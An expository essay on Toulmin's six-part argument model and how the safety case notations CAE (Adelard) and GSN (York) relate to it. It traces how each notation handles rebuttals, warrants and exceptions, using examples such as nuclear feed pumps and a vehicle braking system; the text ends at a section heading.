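# Toulmin's argument model and the safety case notations CAE and GSN

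## Toulmin's six-part model and what a rebuttal does

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for systems such as defence equipment, aircraft and railways, often because a regulator has to approve the system before it enters service. Two common notations for diagramming these arguments are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. Writers on safety usually trace both to a model of argument that the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. In his model an argument has six parts, one of which, the rebuttal, states the circumstances in which the conclusion would not hold.

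British defence projects take their definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, Def Stan 00-056. The ministry's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), quotes it: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. ASEMS lists factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information as evidence, but none of this establishes safety by itself. If a railway brake has stopped a train in ten thousand trials on a dry test track, somebody still has to explain why those trials bear on a wet line in November, and a reviewer has to be able to find and dispute that explanation. The guidance also lets a project go ahead with "caveats" on its safety case, such as limits on how people may use the equipment while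 information is missing. An engineer writing a safety case therefore needs some account of how facts support a conclusion and what could undermine that support. Toulmin's book contains one, though he wrote it for quite different readers.

### Formal logic and the law court

In *The Uses of Argument*, Toulmin (1958) attacked the assumption, which he found in most English-speaking philosophers of his day, that any significant argument can take the form of a strict deduction, like a proof in Euclid. In his preface to the 2003 edition he wrote that he had never meant to offer a theory of argumentation, still less an analytical model, and he called "the Toulmin model" one of the book's "unforeseen by-products". British philosophers mostly disliked the book. Peter Strawson condemned it in the BBC's weekly, *The Listener*, and a colleague at Leeds called it "Toulmin's anti-logic book". It found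 its readers in American departments of speech communication, and by 1963 Toulmin could also report a warm welcome from students of law, psychology and the physical sciences.

Toulmin's complaint is easiest to see in an argument that looks like a perfect deduction. All of Jack's sisters have red hair, and Anne is his sister, so Anne must have red hair. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains that, in Toulmin's view, the evidence contains the conclusion only if the speaker can see all the sisters at that moment, in which case the speaker should simply look instead of arguing. Normally the speaker checked the sisters' hair some time ago, and Anne may since have dyed hers or gone white. Toulmin called an argument analytic if its evidence contains the conclusion and substantial otherwise, and he thought nearly all practical arguments were substantial.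 Mathematics seemed to be an exception, which made it a poor model for other kinds of argument. A safety argument is substantial because it uses past trials to draw conclusions about future journeys.

Toulmin looked to the law court for a better model. He observed that logicians since Aristotle had set arguments out three propositions at a time, two premises and a conclusion. A lawyer has to distinguish many more kinds of statement, including statements of claim, testimony about events, interpretations of a statute, claims to exemption from a law, and verdicts. Toulmin wanted a pattern for arguments in general that was "no less sophisticated than is required in the law". His rebuttal most closely resembles the claim to exemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes that he was building here on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart had brought the word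 "defeasible" into the philosophy of law in 1948 to describe conclusions that hold unless something defeats them.

### The six parts and the questions behind them

Toulmin builds his layout from an exchange between a person who asserts something and a challenger. In his example, the person asserts that Harry is a British subject, which is the claim. The challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the person answers that Harry was born in Bermuda, which is the data (Toulmin later preferred "grounds"). The challenger may deny that Harry was born there. Toulmin says that a preliminary argument has to settle this and then proceeds as if it had, so his layout has no place for a dispute about the data.

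A challenger who accepts that the man was born in Bermuda can still ask, "How do you get there?" The answer has to be a general rule, because the same question would arise about any further facts. Here the rule is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin calls this rule the warrant, and he compares the distinction between data and warrant to the one lawyers draw between questions of fact and questions of law.

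Next the challenger can question the warrant itself. *Introduction* (Hitchcock and Verheij, 2006), the opening chapter of a volume on the Toulmin model, words the question as "Why do you think that?" The answer is the backing, which here is the statutes that govern the nationality of people born in British colonies. The kind of backing varies by field. The warrant that a whale will be a mammal rests on a system of classification, and the warrant that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim rests on statistics, although all three warrants serve the same function.

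The Bermuda rule holds generally but not always, so Harry is only *presumably* a British subject. The word "presumably" is the qualifier, which shows how strongly the data support the claim. A court will also want to know whether special facts make this case an exception to the rule, and the last part, the rebuttal, states such facts. The full argument is: Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, since people born there generally are, on account of the statutes, unless both his parents were aliens.

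Toulmin explained why he did not simply add "his parents were not aliens" to the data. He argued that Harry's birth in Bermuda and the facts about his parents both bear on his nationality, but in different ways. The birth establishes a presumption by itself, whereas the facts about the parents only remove one threat to a presumption that already exists. A person can therefore make out a case for a claim without first disproving every exception to it.

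In Toulmin's model, a warrant is a licence to infer the claim from the grounds. Readers trained in the older logic tend to treat it as a premise the speaker left out, and David Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that they lose what is valuable in the idea. The speaker presents the claim as following from the grounds in accordance with the warrant, not as following from the warrant itself. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind this step might cover anything no more dangerous than alcohol, anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing, or something wider still. Anyone looking for a hidden premise has to decide which of these rules the argument contains. Hitchcock thinks that question has no answer, and that the useful question is whether any of the possible rules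 has good support.

Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Tjark Kruiger objected that in practice nobody can tell data from warrants. Hitchcock tested the distinction on 50 arguments, sampled at random from the English-language monographs in a university library, and had no difficulty with 49 of them, but he is an expert and did the sorting himself. James Klumpp, whose work Hitchcock and Verheij summarise, reports that students of speech communication find the distinction very hard to apply. James Freeman wanted warrants kept out of argument diagrams because they are not part of what people actually say. Hitchcock concedes that a diagram should generally omit the warrant, which comes in when someone evaluates the argument. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to review safety arguments in diagram form, because the reviewer has to judge the step that the diagram omits.

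### What a rebuttal attacks

On a single page of the 1958 book, Toulmin described the rebuttal both as conditions under which the warrant's general authority "would have to be set aside" and as circumstances "capable of defeating or rebutting the warranted conclusion". His two examples show the difference. If both of Harry's parents were aliens, the Bermuda rule does not show that he is British, but he may be British by some other route. If he has become a naturalised American, there is some reason to think that he is not British.

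Toulmin returned to the point in a textbook, *An Introduction to Reasoning*, written with Richard Rieke and Allan Janik. Bex and Prakken (2026), in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, quote its second edition (1984), where the exceptional condition would "undercut (i.e., withdraw the authority of the warrant for) the inference". That favours the first reading. But the examples are less clear than the definition, and Bex and Prakken find that in several of them the rebuttal also seems to support the opposite conclusion.

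The American philosopher John Pollock drew a distinction that Toulmin did not make in 1958. Suppose that P is a reason to believe Q, though not a conclusive one. A defeater is a further fact R, consistent with P, such that P and R together are no longer a reason to believe Q. R is a *rebutting* defeater if it is also a reason to believe that Q is false. It is an *undercutting* defeater if it attacks only the connection between P and Q. For example, if a vase looks red, a reliable witness who has seen it in daylight and calls it white provides a rebutting defeater. The discovery that a red lamp is shining on the vase provides an undercutting one. It is no reason to think the vase isn't red, because red vases also look red under red lamps, but the vase's appearance no longer indicates its colour. Pollock does not seem to have got this distinction from Toulmin; Verheij traces Pollock's work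 on the subject back to 1967 and finds no direct influence. The mismatch between their vocabularies causes confusion, because a Toulmin rebuttal, on the textbook's reading, is an *undercutting* defeater.

Work on formal argumentation adds a third kind of attack, undermining, which targets the evidence. Someone who shows that Harry was born in London undermines the argument. Bex and Prakken say that Toulmin does not consider attacks on grounds. Toulmin's remark about preliminary arguments shows that he knew of such attacks, but he left them out of his layout. In a safety case the omission would be serious, because one false test record can defeat an argument even if every inference in it is sound.

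In *Evaluating Arguments Based on Toulmin's Scheme*, Verheij (2005) counts five statements that an opponent can dispute, even leaving aside the backing.

| What the opponent disputes | Example |
|---|---|
| The data | Harry was born in London |
| The claim | Harry has become a naturalised American |
| The warrant | People born in Bermuda are normally French |
| The link from these data to this claim | Harry has become a naturalised American |
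| The application of the warrant to this case | Both of Harry's parents were aliens |

According to Verheij, Toulmin uses "rebuttal" loosely to cover attacks on the claim, the warrant and the warrant's application, but not the other two types. Naturalisation appears twice in the table, and later in the paper Verheij also uses it against the application of the warrant. Because the same fact can be used in different types of attack, the opponent has to say what it is a reason against, and the answer changes the result. A successful attack on the claim defeats it, while a successful attack on the link leaves the claim unevaluated, with no reason for or against it. If the claim is that a brake is safe, the first attack shows that the brake is unsafe, and the second shows only that its safety has not been established.

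### Petersen the Swede

Bex and Prakken wanted a logic that stays as close to Toulmin as possible, and they chose the narrow reading: a rebuttal makes the warrant inapplicable and does nothing else. In their translation of his scheme into ASPIC+, an established framework for formal argumentation, a warrant *w* has this form:

*w*: G1, …, Gn, Backed(*w*), ∼R ⇒ C

The Gs are the grounds and C is the claim. Backed(*w*) means that the warrant has its backing, and the double arrow marks a step that can fail. The sign ∼ is weak negation, so ∼R holds unless someone has shown R. Verheij's example is the legal rule that a person has legal capacity unless someone can show that they are a minor. Under ordinary negation, the person would first have to prove that they were of age.

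Their worked example is another of Toulmin's. Petersen is a Swede, and a Swede can be taken almost certainly not to be a Roman Catholic, so almost certainly Petersen is not one. Bex and Prakken add an exception, birth in a Roman Catholic country, and a second argument that supports the warrant with a survey:

- *w1*: Swede, Backed(*w1*), ∼Born in a Roman Catholic country ⇒ Not a Roman Catholic
- *w2*: Under 2% of the sample Roman Catholic, Backed(*w2*), ∼Biased sample ⇒ Backed(*w1*)

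If nobody objects, the second rule supplies the backing for the first, and the first yields the conclusion about Petersen. If someone shows that Petersen was born in a Roman Catholic country, the default assumption in *w1* fails and the conclusion no longer follows. This doesn't show that Petersen *is* a Roman Catholic, and the system could not derive that anyway, because Bex and Prakken left ordinary negation out of its language. If someone instead shows that the sample is biased, *w1* loses its backing and the inference fails for every Swede. Bex and Prakken credit Jaap Hage's work on legal reasoning for this distinction between showing an exception to a good rule and removing the support for the rule itself.

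Formally, an argument attacks another only if its claim is the exception written into the other argument, or into one of the smaller arguments that make it up. Bex and Prakken prove that these attacks carry over exactly into ASPIC+, so standard methods can determine which arguments survive. Because the translation makes ∼R a premise, an attack on it technically counts as undermining, though it has the effect of an undercutting defeater.

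A listed rebuttal therefore has no effect by itself. Toulmin wrote of conditions that "might be capable" of defeating the conclusion, and Bex and Prakken emphasise "might". The phrase "unless both his parents were aliens" names a possible exception, but somebody must still argue that the parents were aliens. Toulmin never discussed where such an argument would come from, so Bex and Prakken supply it as a second argument whose claim is the rebuttal, R. Verheij's calculations give a similar result. The claim that Harry is British stays justified while his naturalisation is only an open issue, but it is no longer justified once naturalisation is among the assumptions.

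The second argument may have exceptions of its own. Verheij takes a case from Dutch tort law in which someone breaks another person's window and so, presumably, acts unlawfully. If the defendant replies that an official ordered it, the claim of unlawfulness is no longer justified. But if the official had no authority to give the order, the defence fails and the original claim is justified again, an effect logicians call reinstatement.

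In both systems, then, a claim stands unless someone raises a rebuttal. That does little harm in a seminar on Harry's passport, but it matters more in a safety argument. Suppose the argument for the railway brake carries the rider "unless there is ice on the rails". If nobody has looked into ice, the claim is logically as strong as if somebody had ruled ice out. Toulmin, Rieke and Janik listed a good understanding of possible rebuttals among the merits of an argument, but Hitchcock and Verheij point out that they did not elaborate. Hitchcock later proposed a stricter test in a chapter of the same volume. The reasoner must be justified in assuming that no exception applies, for example because a reasonably long search has found none.

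## Adelard's Claims-Arguments-Evidence

CAE grew out of safety work on British nuclear reactors. Its developers later named Toulmin as a source, but their 1995 and 1998 papers do not mention him. Those papers deal with exceptions by calculating how often they will occur, a method Toulmin never proposed.

### From Sizewell B to the ASCAD manual

British nuclear engineers had written safety cases since the 1950s, usually as a narrative about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering the pressurised water reactor, an American design in which computers did more of the work, including emergency shutdown. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reports that the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the safety case. They solved this by requiring an argument that explained how the evidence showed that the design met its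 goals. Rushby learned some of this history from Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, who had worked on the assessment.

The reactor became Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. In *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Bishop (2010) trace their method to the time of the public inquiry into the reactor, when they and their colleague Peter Froome worked on its protection system, which shuts the reactor down. They were recalling this decades later. The earliest written record of the method comes from SHIP, an EU-funded research project on major industrial hazards.

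Every software fault is a design fault, since code does not wear out. The SHIP researchers therefore thought that methods developed for software might also deal with design faults in a whole plant. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) described a safety case with four elements. A *claim* is about a property of the system or one of its subsystems. *Evidence* is what the argument starts from, and can be an established fact, an assumption, or a sub-claim supported by a lower-level argument. The *argument* links the evidence to the claim by following an *inference rule*.

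Because a sub-claim can serve as evidence, arguments can nest to any depth. Early in a project, some sub-claims may only be design targets. Engineers replace them with facts or fuller arguments as they build the system. If the finished system deviates from a target, they can trace the effect on the claims above it.

Bishop and Bloomfield distinguished three types of argument by the evidence and the inference rule that each uses.

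| Type | Evidence | Inference rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Axioms | Predicate logic | A plant holds too little of two chemicals to form a critical explosive mass |
| Probabilistic | Component failure rates, assumptions of independence | Statistical analysis | An estimate of how often a system will fail dangerously |
| Qualitative | Adherence to standards, design rules or guidance | An acceptance criterion | A development process complies with a quality standard |

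They wanted each argument tree to use one type of argument, or to convert the results where types met. If a deterministic argument shows that a subsystem has no design faults, a probabilistic argument above it can use a failure rate of zero for that subsystem. However, the deterministic argument holds only for a model of the plant and under stated assumptions, so the zero depends on the accuracy of both.

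Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, kept the four elements almost unchanged and urged engineers to develop the safety case alongside the system. Their example of not doing so was the reactor protection system at Darlington in Canada. Assessing its software took around 50 man-years, probably more than writing it had taken, and delayed the reactor's start-up. In the same year Adelard published ASCAD, its safety case development manual. According to the 2010 paper, much of the manual came from British nuclear research, including work on keeping a safety case up to date and analyses of the cases for reactor pressure vessels.

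### The debt to Toulmin

In the SHIP paper, Bishop and Bloomfield say their structure draws on mathematical logic, formal methods for proving programs correct, fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures) and the Safety Argument Manager, a software tool from York. None of the paper's ten references is by Toulmin. The 1998 paper does not cite him either, but that means less because it has only three references, to two research projects and a software demonstration.

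Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra first named Toulmin as a source in 2004. They wrote in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that his work "is the basis of" ASCAD, together with their own experience of real safety cases, including Sizewell B. In 2010 Bloomfield and Bishop called their work similar to Toulmin's approach "although developed somewhat independently".

Both statements could be true, since the first is about the 1998 manual and the second is about a line of work going back to Sizewell B. The authors may have come across Toulmin after 1995, in time for him to influence how the manual presented a structure they already had. They may also have picked up some of his ideas earlier and indirectly, through the York tool. Rushby reports that some of the people who developed structured safety cases in the 1990s drew on Toulmin, but he does not say which.

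The SHIP paper is the best evidence on the structure itself, and it favours the 2010 account. It listed its sources when the work was new, and there was no obvious reason to leave out a philosopher whose scheme had been used. Later recollections can be a few years out. For example, the 2010 account credits ASCAD with what had become the customary definition of a safety case, "a documented body of evidence" that provides "a convincing and valid argument" for adequate safety, but the SHIP paper had given the same definition, word for word, three years before the manual.

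The 2004 paper also equates Adelard's claim with Toulmin's claim, its evidence with his grounds (the data), and its argument with his warrant and backing combined. Bishop and colleagues summarise Toulmin as holding that arguments consist of these four parts. They mention neither of his other two, the qualifier and the rebuttal, and so omit his provision for exceptions.

The warrant had also become less prominent. In 1995 and 1998 the inference rule was a separate element and served much the same purpose as a warrant. By 2004 it was no longer listed as an element, so in this respect CAE was closer to Toulmin before papers on it began to cite him. Adelard's current description of the notation, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, makes even the argument node optional. An author may connect a claim directly to its support if the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands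 it well, which leaves a reviewer from outside that audience to guess the warrant.

### Feed pumps, second chains and other places for doubt

CAE has no element for a rebuttal or a qualifier, but an example in the SHIP paper includes the equivalent of both. In it, engineers show by a deterministic argument that a plant is safe provided "at least two feed pumps will always be available". Pumps break down, so this assumption will sometimes be false. The engineers calculate the chance of that separately and use the result to qualify the claim, which becomes a 0.999 chance per year of safe operation. In Toulmin's layout, having fewer than two pumps available would be the rebuttal, and the 0.999 chance would be the qualifier.

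| Toulmin's part | The feed pump argument |
|---|---|
| Data | The design of the plant |
| Warrant | A plant of this design stays safe while it has the pumps it needs |
| Backing | Validation of the model, and an independent check of the proof |
| Qualifier | With a chance of 0.999 per year |
| Rebuttal | Unless fewer than two feed pumps are available |
| Claim | The plant operates safely |

Bishop and Bloomfield give only the claim, the condition and the number. The other entries follow from their general requirements for deterministic arguments. Their assumption that two pumps are available is the negation of the rebuttal.

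The arithmetic is short. Let A mean that at least two pumps are available throughout the year, and S that the plant operates safely throughout the year. The proof shows that A implies S, so S is at least as probable as A:

P(S) ≥ P(A) = 0.999

The figure is a lower bound because a plant with only one working pump may still run for the year without an accident. Losing the second pump is an undercutting defeater, like the alien parents in the argument about Harry.

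In Toulmin's scheme, as Bex and Prakken formalised it, the claim would stand until somebody showed that the pumps had failed. In SHIP, whoever writes the case must work out beforehand how often they will fail, and the paper's diagram of a safety case attaches a "probability of violation" to the assumption. This is a better way to handle exceptions such as ice on the rails, but only if somebody has thought of them and can estimate their rate. If both pumps draw on the same tank and the proof overlooks an empty tank, the true chance of safe operation may be lower than 0.999, and the calculation will not reveal this.

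Bishop and Bloomfield accepted that any safety argument might contain mistakes of this kind. They proposed supporting the claim with two chains of argument, each sufficient by itself, and avoiding assumptions common to both. They found this pattern in an existing safety case for a nuclear pressure vessel. One chain relied on fracture mechanics and on two safeguards, regular inspection for cracks and continuous monitoring for leaks. The other relied on the service record of similar vessels. A study of a boiler control system had only one chain, and they thought that plant ideally needed an independent safety system as well. They considered a second argument and a second system interchangeable, so one argument for each system is enough if there are two diverse systems, but a single system needs two.

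The benefit of a second chain is harder to estimate. If each chain leaves 10% doubt about the claim and the chains fail independently, 1% doubt remains (0.1 × 0.1). A second chain does help, but Bloomfield and Bishop report mathematical work showing that engineers cannot expect it to reduce doubt that far. The 10% measures an expert's doubt about the claim, whereas the 0.999 for the feed pumps describes how often equipment will work.

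A second chain of argument protects the claim against a flaw in the first even if nobody finds the flaw, which a list of rebuttals cannot do. It does not protect the claim against evidence that the claim is false. If a vessel of the same design bursts in service, the engineers have to explain the accident no matter how many chains they have drawn.

In 2004 Bishop and colleagues observed that safety cases mix claims about the system with claims about the case itself, such as that its evidence is of good quality or that its argument is adequate. They called the latter "meta-claims" and proposed a separate tree for them. The main tree would argue that the system behaves safely, and the second would cover the quality of the evidence, whether the case was about the right components, and whether it characterised the environment adequately. An objection to a test record, which Toulmin left to a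 preliminary argument, would belong in this second tree.

Adelard also explains safety justification with a triangle, whose corners are claims about the system's behaviour, compliance with standards, and known vulnerabilities. At the vulnerabilities corner, engineers work from the bottom up, showing that each potential weakness of the system is not a problem. This is the part of Adelard's method closest to looking for rebuttals and answering them, but CAE belongs to the claims corner. Adelard says that a project can combine the approaches, especially if it uses off-the-shelf components, but CAE has no separate symbol for a vulnerability.

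In 2010, Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that a case could become "very cluttered" if challenges and rebuttals were nodes in it, and suggested putting them in a linked "meta-case". Adelard later added such nodes to its editing software, *ASCE*, whose 2022 datasheet lists defeater nodes among the new features, along with a control for hiding them.

In the same 2010 paper, Bloomfield and Bishop argued that CAE was "much more like Toulmin's" scheme than a purely graphical notation could be. They wrote that context and assumptions are often rich and complicated, so it is best to explain them in narrative text and use the diagram for the overall structure. In their view, reducing the reasoning to a flow chart would go against the spirit of Toulmin. Their argument has some merit, because prose can easily include an "unless" or a "presumably". But CAE does not require the author to write one, and they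 conceded that in practice "argumentation is seldom explicit".

### Building blocks and side-claims

Adelard was by then working on a more rigorous way to break claims down. Bloomfield and Bishop describe a study of safety cases from a range of industries that found only a limited number of strategies. For example, safety case authors split a system into components or functions, split a property into several attributes, or argued that a new system only improved on the old one. A decomposition is complete only if the sub-claims demonstrate the higher claim, which requires an extra "side-condition". The researchers used the proof tool PVS to establish that the approach was sound. An engineer could then pick a type of decomposition and work through a checklist for its side-condition.

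*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) presents a set of standard, reusable argument fragments derived from the structure of real cases. Rushby describes five types of block. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution carries a claim over from one system to an equivalent one, and concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. Calculation derives a claim from others, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence that directly supports it. Each block has a place for a side-condition, which Rushby calls a side-warrant and later work calls a side-claim, and an optional place for backing. Rushby says that these elements derive from Toulmin, and the shared terms "warrant" and "backing" strongly suggest that he is right.

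His examples show why the side-claim matters. If no component of a program can generate a runtime exception, it may be reasonable to conclude that the whole program can't either. But an aircraft is not safe just because its wheels, its rudder and its wings are each safe. The two arguments have the same form, and a diagram showing only claims and sub-claims would make them look equally good. For a system X with parts X1 to Xn, a sound decomposition needs a side-claim W such that

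C1(X1) ∧ … ∧ Cn(Xn) ∧ W ⇒ C(X)

Here C is the property claimed for the whole system, C1 to Cn are the properties claimed for its parts, and ∧ means "and". Suppose the system has to respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The total is 9, but the conclusion follows only if the times can be added together and the mechanism connecting the subsystems uses no more than the remaining millisecond. The author has to state both conditions in W and support them.

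The warrant is explicit again, but it now works differently. Toulmin's warrant allowed for exceptions, whereas a side-claim is a further premise, and if it is true, the sub-claims guarantee the claim. In Toulmin's scheme, a challenger could raise a slow connection between two subsystems as a rebuttal. In a CAE block, the author must rule it out to establish W, so any uncertainty about the connection becomes uncertainty about whether W is true. The step from sub-claims to claim is now a strict deduction, which Toulmin thought practical arguments could rarely achieve. Rushby would not object to this change. He calls Toulmin's influence on the pioneers of assurance cases "unfortunate" because Toulmin gave up the separation between reasoning and subject matter that Rushby regards as the hallmark of logic.

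## York's Goal Structuring Notation

GSN came out of two research projects at the University of York, ASAM and ASAM-II. ASAM stands for "A Safety Argument Manager", and the projects' software, SAM, is the York tool that Adelard's researchers named among their sources in 1995. York's researchers began with Toulmin's layout, found that it did not give engineers what they needed, and built a new notation around goals. Their method still requires engineers to look for exceptions and deal with them, but the diagrams have no regular symbol for an exception.

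### From Toulmin's layout to goal structures

According to *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a statement the University of York wrote around 2013 for a national assessment of research, the ASAM researchers first tried to apply Toulmin's work directly to industrial safety cases. Their users in industry, however, needed a notation that could present reasoning at several levels of abstraction. Toulmin's layout shows a single step from data to claim. An engineer can chain steps by using the claim of one as the data of the next, but the layout does little to help a manager who wants to see the whole argument before the fault trees. York therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering, such as Axel van Lamsweerde's KAOS method, in which engineers break down the goals for a new system into more specific ones. The researchers first called the results "goal hierarchies".

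Universities write such statements to impress, but York had little reason to report that the first attempt did not work unless this was true. Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011), produced by a group that included York, Adelard and the Ministry of Defence, names the same two influences. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces all safety argument notations to Toulmin.

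The influence is harder to see in the 1990s. *Safety Case Development* (Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, 1995) cites neither Toulmin nor KAOS among its 19 references. This omission is less significant than Adelard's, because the paper refers readers to two previous papers for the early work on goal structuring, one of them John McDermid's 1994 article on SAM. Still, its vocabulary comes from requirements engineering. It defines a goal as "a requirement, target or constraint to be met by the system", usually one that some stakeholder "owns". In the 2011 standard, by contrast, a goal presents a claim.

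Between those two documents came the doctoral thesis of Tim Kelly, who had joined York as a research student in 1994. York's statement dates the thesis to 1998 in its text and 1999 in its reference list. The early papers had no canonical definition of the notation, and engineers at companies such as Rolls-Royce used it inconsistently. Kelly supplied clearer definitions and a method with six steps, which the standard sets out:

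1. Identify the goal.
2. Define the terms and context it depends on.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. State the basis of that strategy.
5. Work out the sub-goals, and return to the first step for each of them.
6. Stop where evidence can support a goal directly.

An author who expects readers to question a strategy should attach a justification at the fourth step. None of the steps involves stating the conditions under which the argument would fail.

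The method spread widely. According to York's statement, by 2013 Adelard had licensed its ASCE editor to 3,000 users, most of whom used it for GSN, and Adelard reported that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

### What the symbols mean

A GSN diagram starts with a goal at the top and works down through sub-goals to solutions, which refer to evidence. Solid arrows show what supports what, and hollow arrows attach context. The core notation has no arrow for a statement that counts against a goal.

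| GSN element | What it contains | Nearest part in Toulmin | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Claim | A sub-goal also serves as data for the goal above it |
| Strategy | A description of how sub-goals support a goal | Warrant | The argument should still work without it |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Data | It makes no claim itself |
| Context | Definitions, documents, operating limits | None | It fixes what the claim covers |
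| Assumption | A statement left without support | None | It may deny a possible rebuttal |
| Justification | A reason for using a strategy or stating a goal | Backing | On a goal, it may only explain the wording |

Context matters because safety depends on use. Kelly (2003) illustrates this in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* with the example of a house brick. GSN has no symbol for Toulmin's qualifier, but an author can write a probability into a goal, such as less than one occurrence of a hazard in a million years.

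The strategy has moved away from Toulmin's warrant over time. In 1995 Wilson and colleagues described it as a rule that engineers invoke in solving goals, which is close to a licence to infer. If the rule relied on assumptions, the engineers had "an obligation to demonstrate that these assumptions can validly be made". By 2011 the strategy was only an explanation. Origin Consulting advises that an author should be able to remove every strategy from a diagram without affecting the logic, and defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". GSN's version of the warrant grew weaker even as the notation adopted more of the language of argument. Adelard had similarly dropped its inference rule from the list of elements by 2004.

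The standard compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of working. Its example is "Divide both sides by y":

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

The step is valid unless y is zero, in which case the first equation is true for every value of x but the second is true only if x is 3.4. The standard does not mention this exception. A GSN author could add "y is not zero" as an assumption, but Toulmin's layout already includes a place for exceptions.

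### A wrong value in the braking system

Wilson and colleagues demonstrated their notation on an experimental computer-aided braking system for road vehicles. They put four design principles under the top goal, a safe system. The system should offer braking mechanisms at different levels of sophistication, tolerate faults, be highly available, and have no single point of failure that leads to a hazard. They then added a strategy of adopting a design called Mark I, on the grounds that its diverse functions, redundant hardware and data bus should make it safe.

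Mark I has three algorithms for setting the brake pressure. BASIC makes the pressure proportional to how hard and how far the driver pushes the pedal. ENHANCED1 provides anti-lock braking based on the load on each axle, and ENHANCED2 provides full anti-lock braking on each wheel. A monitor uses the value from ENHANCED2 if one arrives, the value from ENHANCED1 if not, and the value from BASIC if neither arrives.

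To find hazards, the engineers took the 11 data flows in the design and asked what would happen if each were missing, unwanted, early, late, detectably wrong or undetectably wrong. That made 66 deviations to consider. One of the hazards they found was "inappropriate control", meaning that the brakes do not respond in proportion to the driver's demand. They then drew a fault tree for it, which reduces to this formula, where ∨ means "or":

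H = W1 ∨ W2 ∨ (N1 ∧ N2 ∧ (M ∨ B ∨ S ∨ A))

H is the hazard. W1 and W2 mean that a wrong value gets through from ENHANCED1 or ENHANCED2, and N1 and N2 mean that these algorithms deliver nothing. The last four letters stand for the possible causes of a wrong value from BASIC: memory corruption, a bus failure, a sensor failure and a fault in the algorithm.

A wrong value from BASIC therefore causes the hazard only if both enhanced algorithms have already dropped out, but a single wrong value from either enhanced algorithm is enough to cause it. The second case contradicts the principle about single failures. Toulmin might have set out the argument this way: Mark I has three algorithms, so presumably no single failure leads to a hazard, unless an enhanced algorithm delivers a wrong value.

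Wilson and colleagues responded with new goals. Each enhanced algorithm should "fail silent", delivering nothing rather than a wrong value, so that the monitor can fall back on the next one. BASIC should have high integrity, which they proposed to achieve with triple modular redundancy, a technique that compares the outputs of three copies. They thus turned the exception into a requirement that it should not occur, whereas Adelard had treated the loss of a feed pump as an assumption with a failure rate. York's version demands more of the engineers, because they have to support each goal with further argument or evidence.

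The diagram shows the fault tree as a solution. It supports the goal of doing a fault tree analysis for this hazard, and any completed fault tree would satisfy that goal, whatever the engineers found. Nothing in the diagram shows that the result counted against the principle higher up.

The repair may also have an exception. Once the enhanced algorithms fail silent, every remaining route to the hazard needs three failures, but these are separate only if they are independent. If one bus failure could silence both enhanced algorithms and corrupt BASIC's value, the system would again have a single point of failure. Wilson and colleagues knew about such conditions. Elsewhere in the paper, they give an example argument that two lanes are enough "so long as the lanes fail independently", supported by an analysis of common failures. The braking diagram has no goal covering independence, although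 it is only a fragment of a much longer study.

### Reviewers, counter-evidence and the "Problem" symbol

The York researchers expected people to object to a safety case, mostly during review. Wilson and colleagues wrote that an assessor who doubted a piece of evidence or an assumption could use the goal structure to see what depended on it. Better still, the developer might notice the flaw and remove it before submitting the case.

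By 2011 the review had four stages. Under Origin Consulting's guidance, reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its structure, then ask whether the author has explained enough. The last stage is "argument criticism and defeat", in which a reviewer might find that the evidence covers only some of the known hazards, or that two apparently independent analyses rely on the same flawed model.

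The guidance then distinguishes two types of challenge, "rebuttal" and "undercutting", which match Pollock's two types of defeater. Its example of undercutting is a driver travelling at 80 mph who seems to be breaking the speed limit but is on a private road. Toulmin would have called the private road a rebuttal, so an engineer who learned the word from this guidance would misread him.

The standard also quotes the 2007 issue of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard, under which engineers were to try to refute the evidence and arguments in a safety case throughout the system's life. They were to document in the safety case their search for counter-evidence and their response to any they found. An annex shows a GSN symbol that could have served this purpose, a shaded box called a "Problem" that is attached to a goal and can hold counter-evidence. The example in the box is an in-service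 trial with several failures that contradicted a fault tree's predictions.

However, the annex discourages engineers from using the symbol and several others, some of which are left over from GSN's use in requirements work. According to the annex, a suitably worded context element can replace the "Problem" without serious loss of meaning. This is hard to accept, because context fixes the scope of a claim, and the main text warns against using it for evidence that supports one. Readers who know that rule will not expect to find evidence *against* a claim there. Yuan and Kelly proposed another way to handle objections, using dialectics, the structured exchange of arguments and replies, to help with reviews.

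### Crosses on a diagram that has to change

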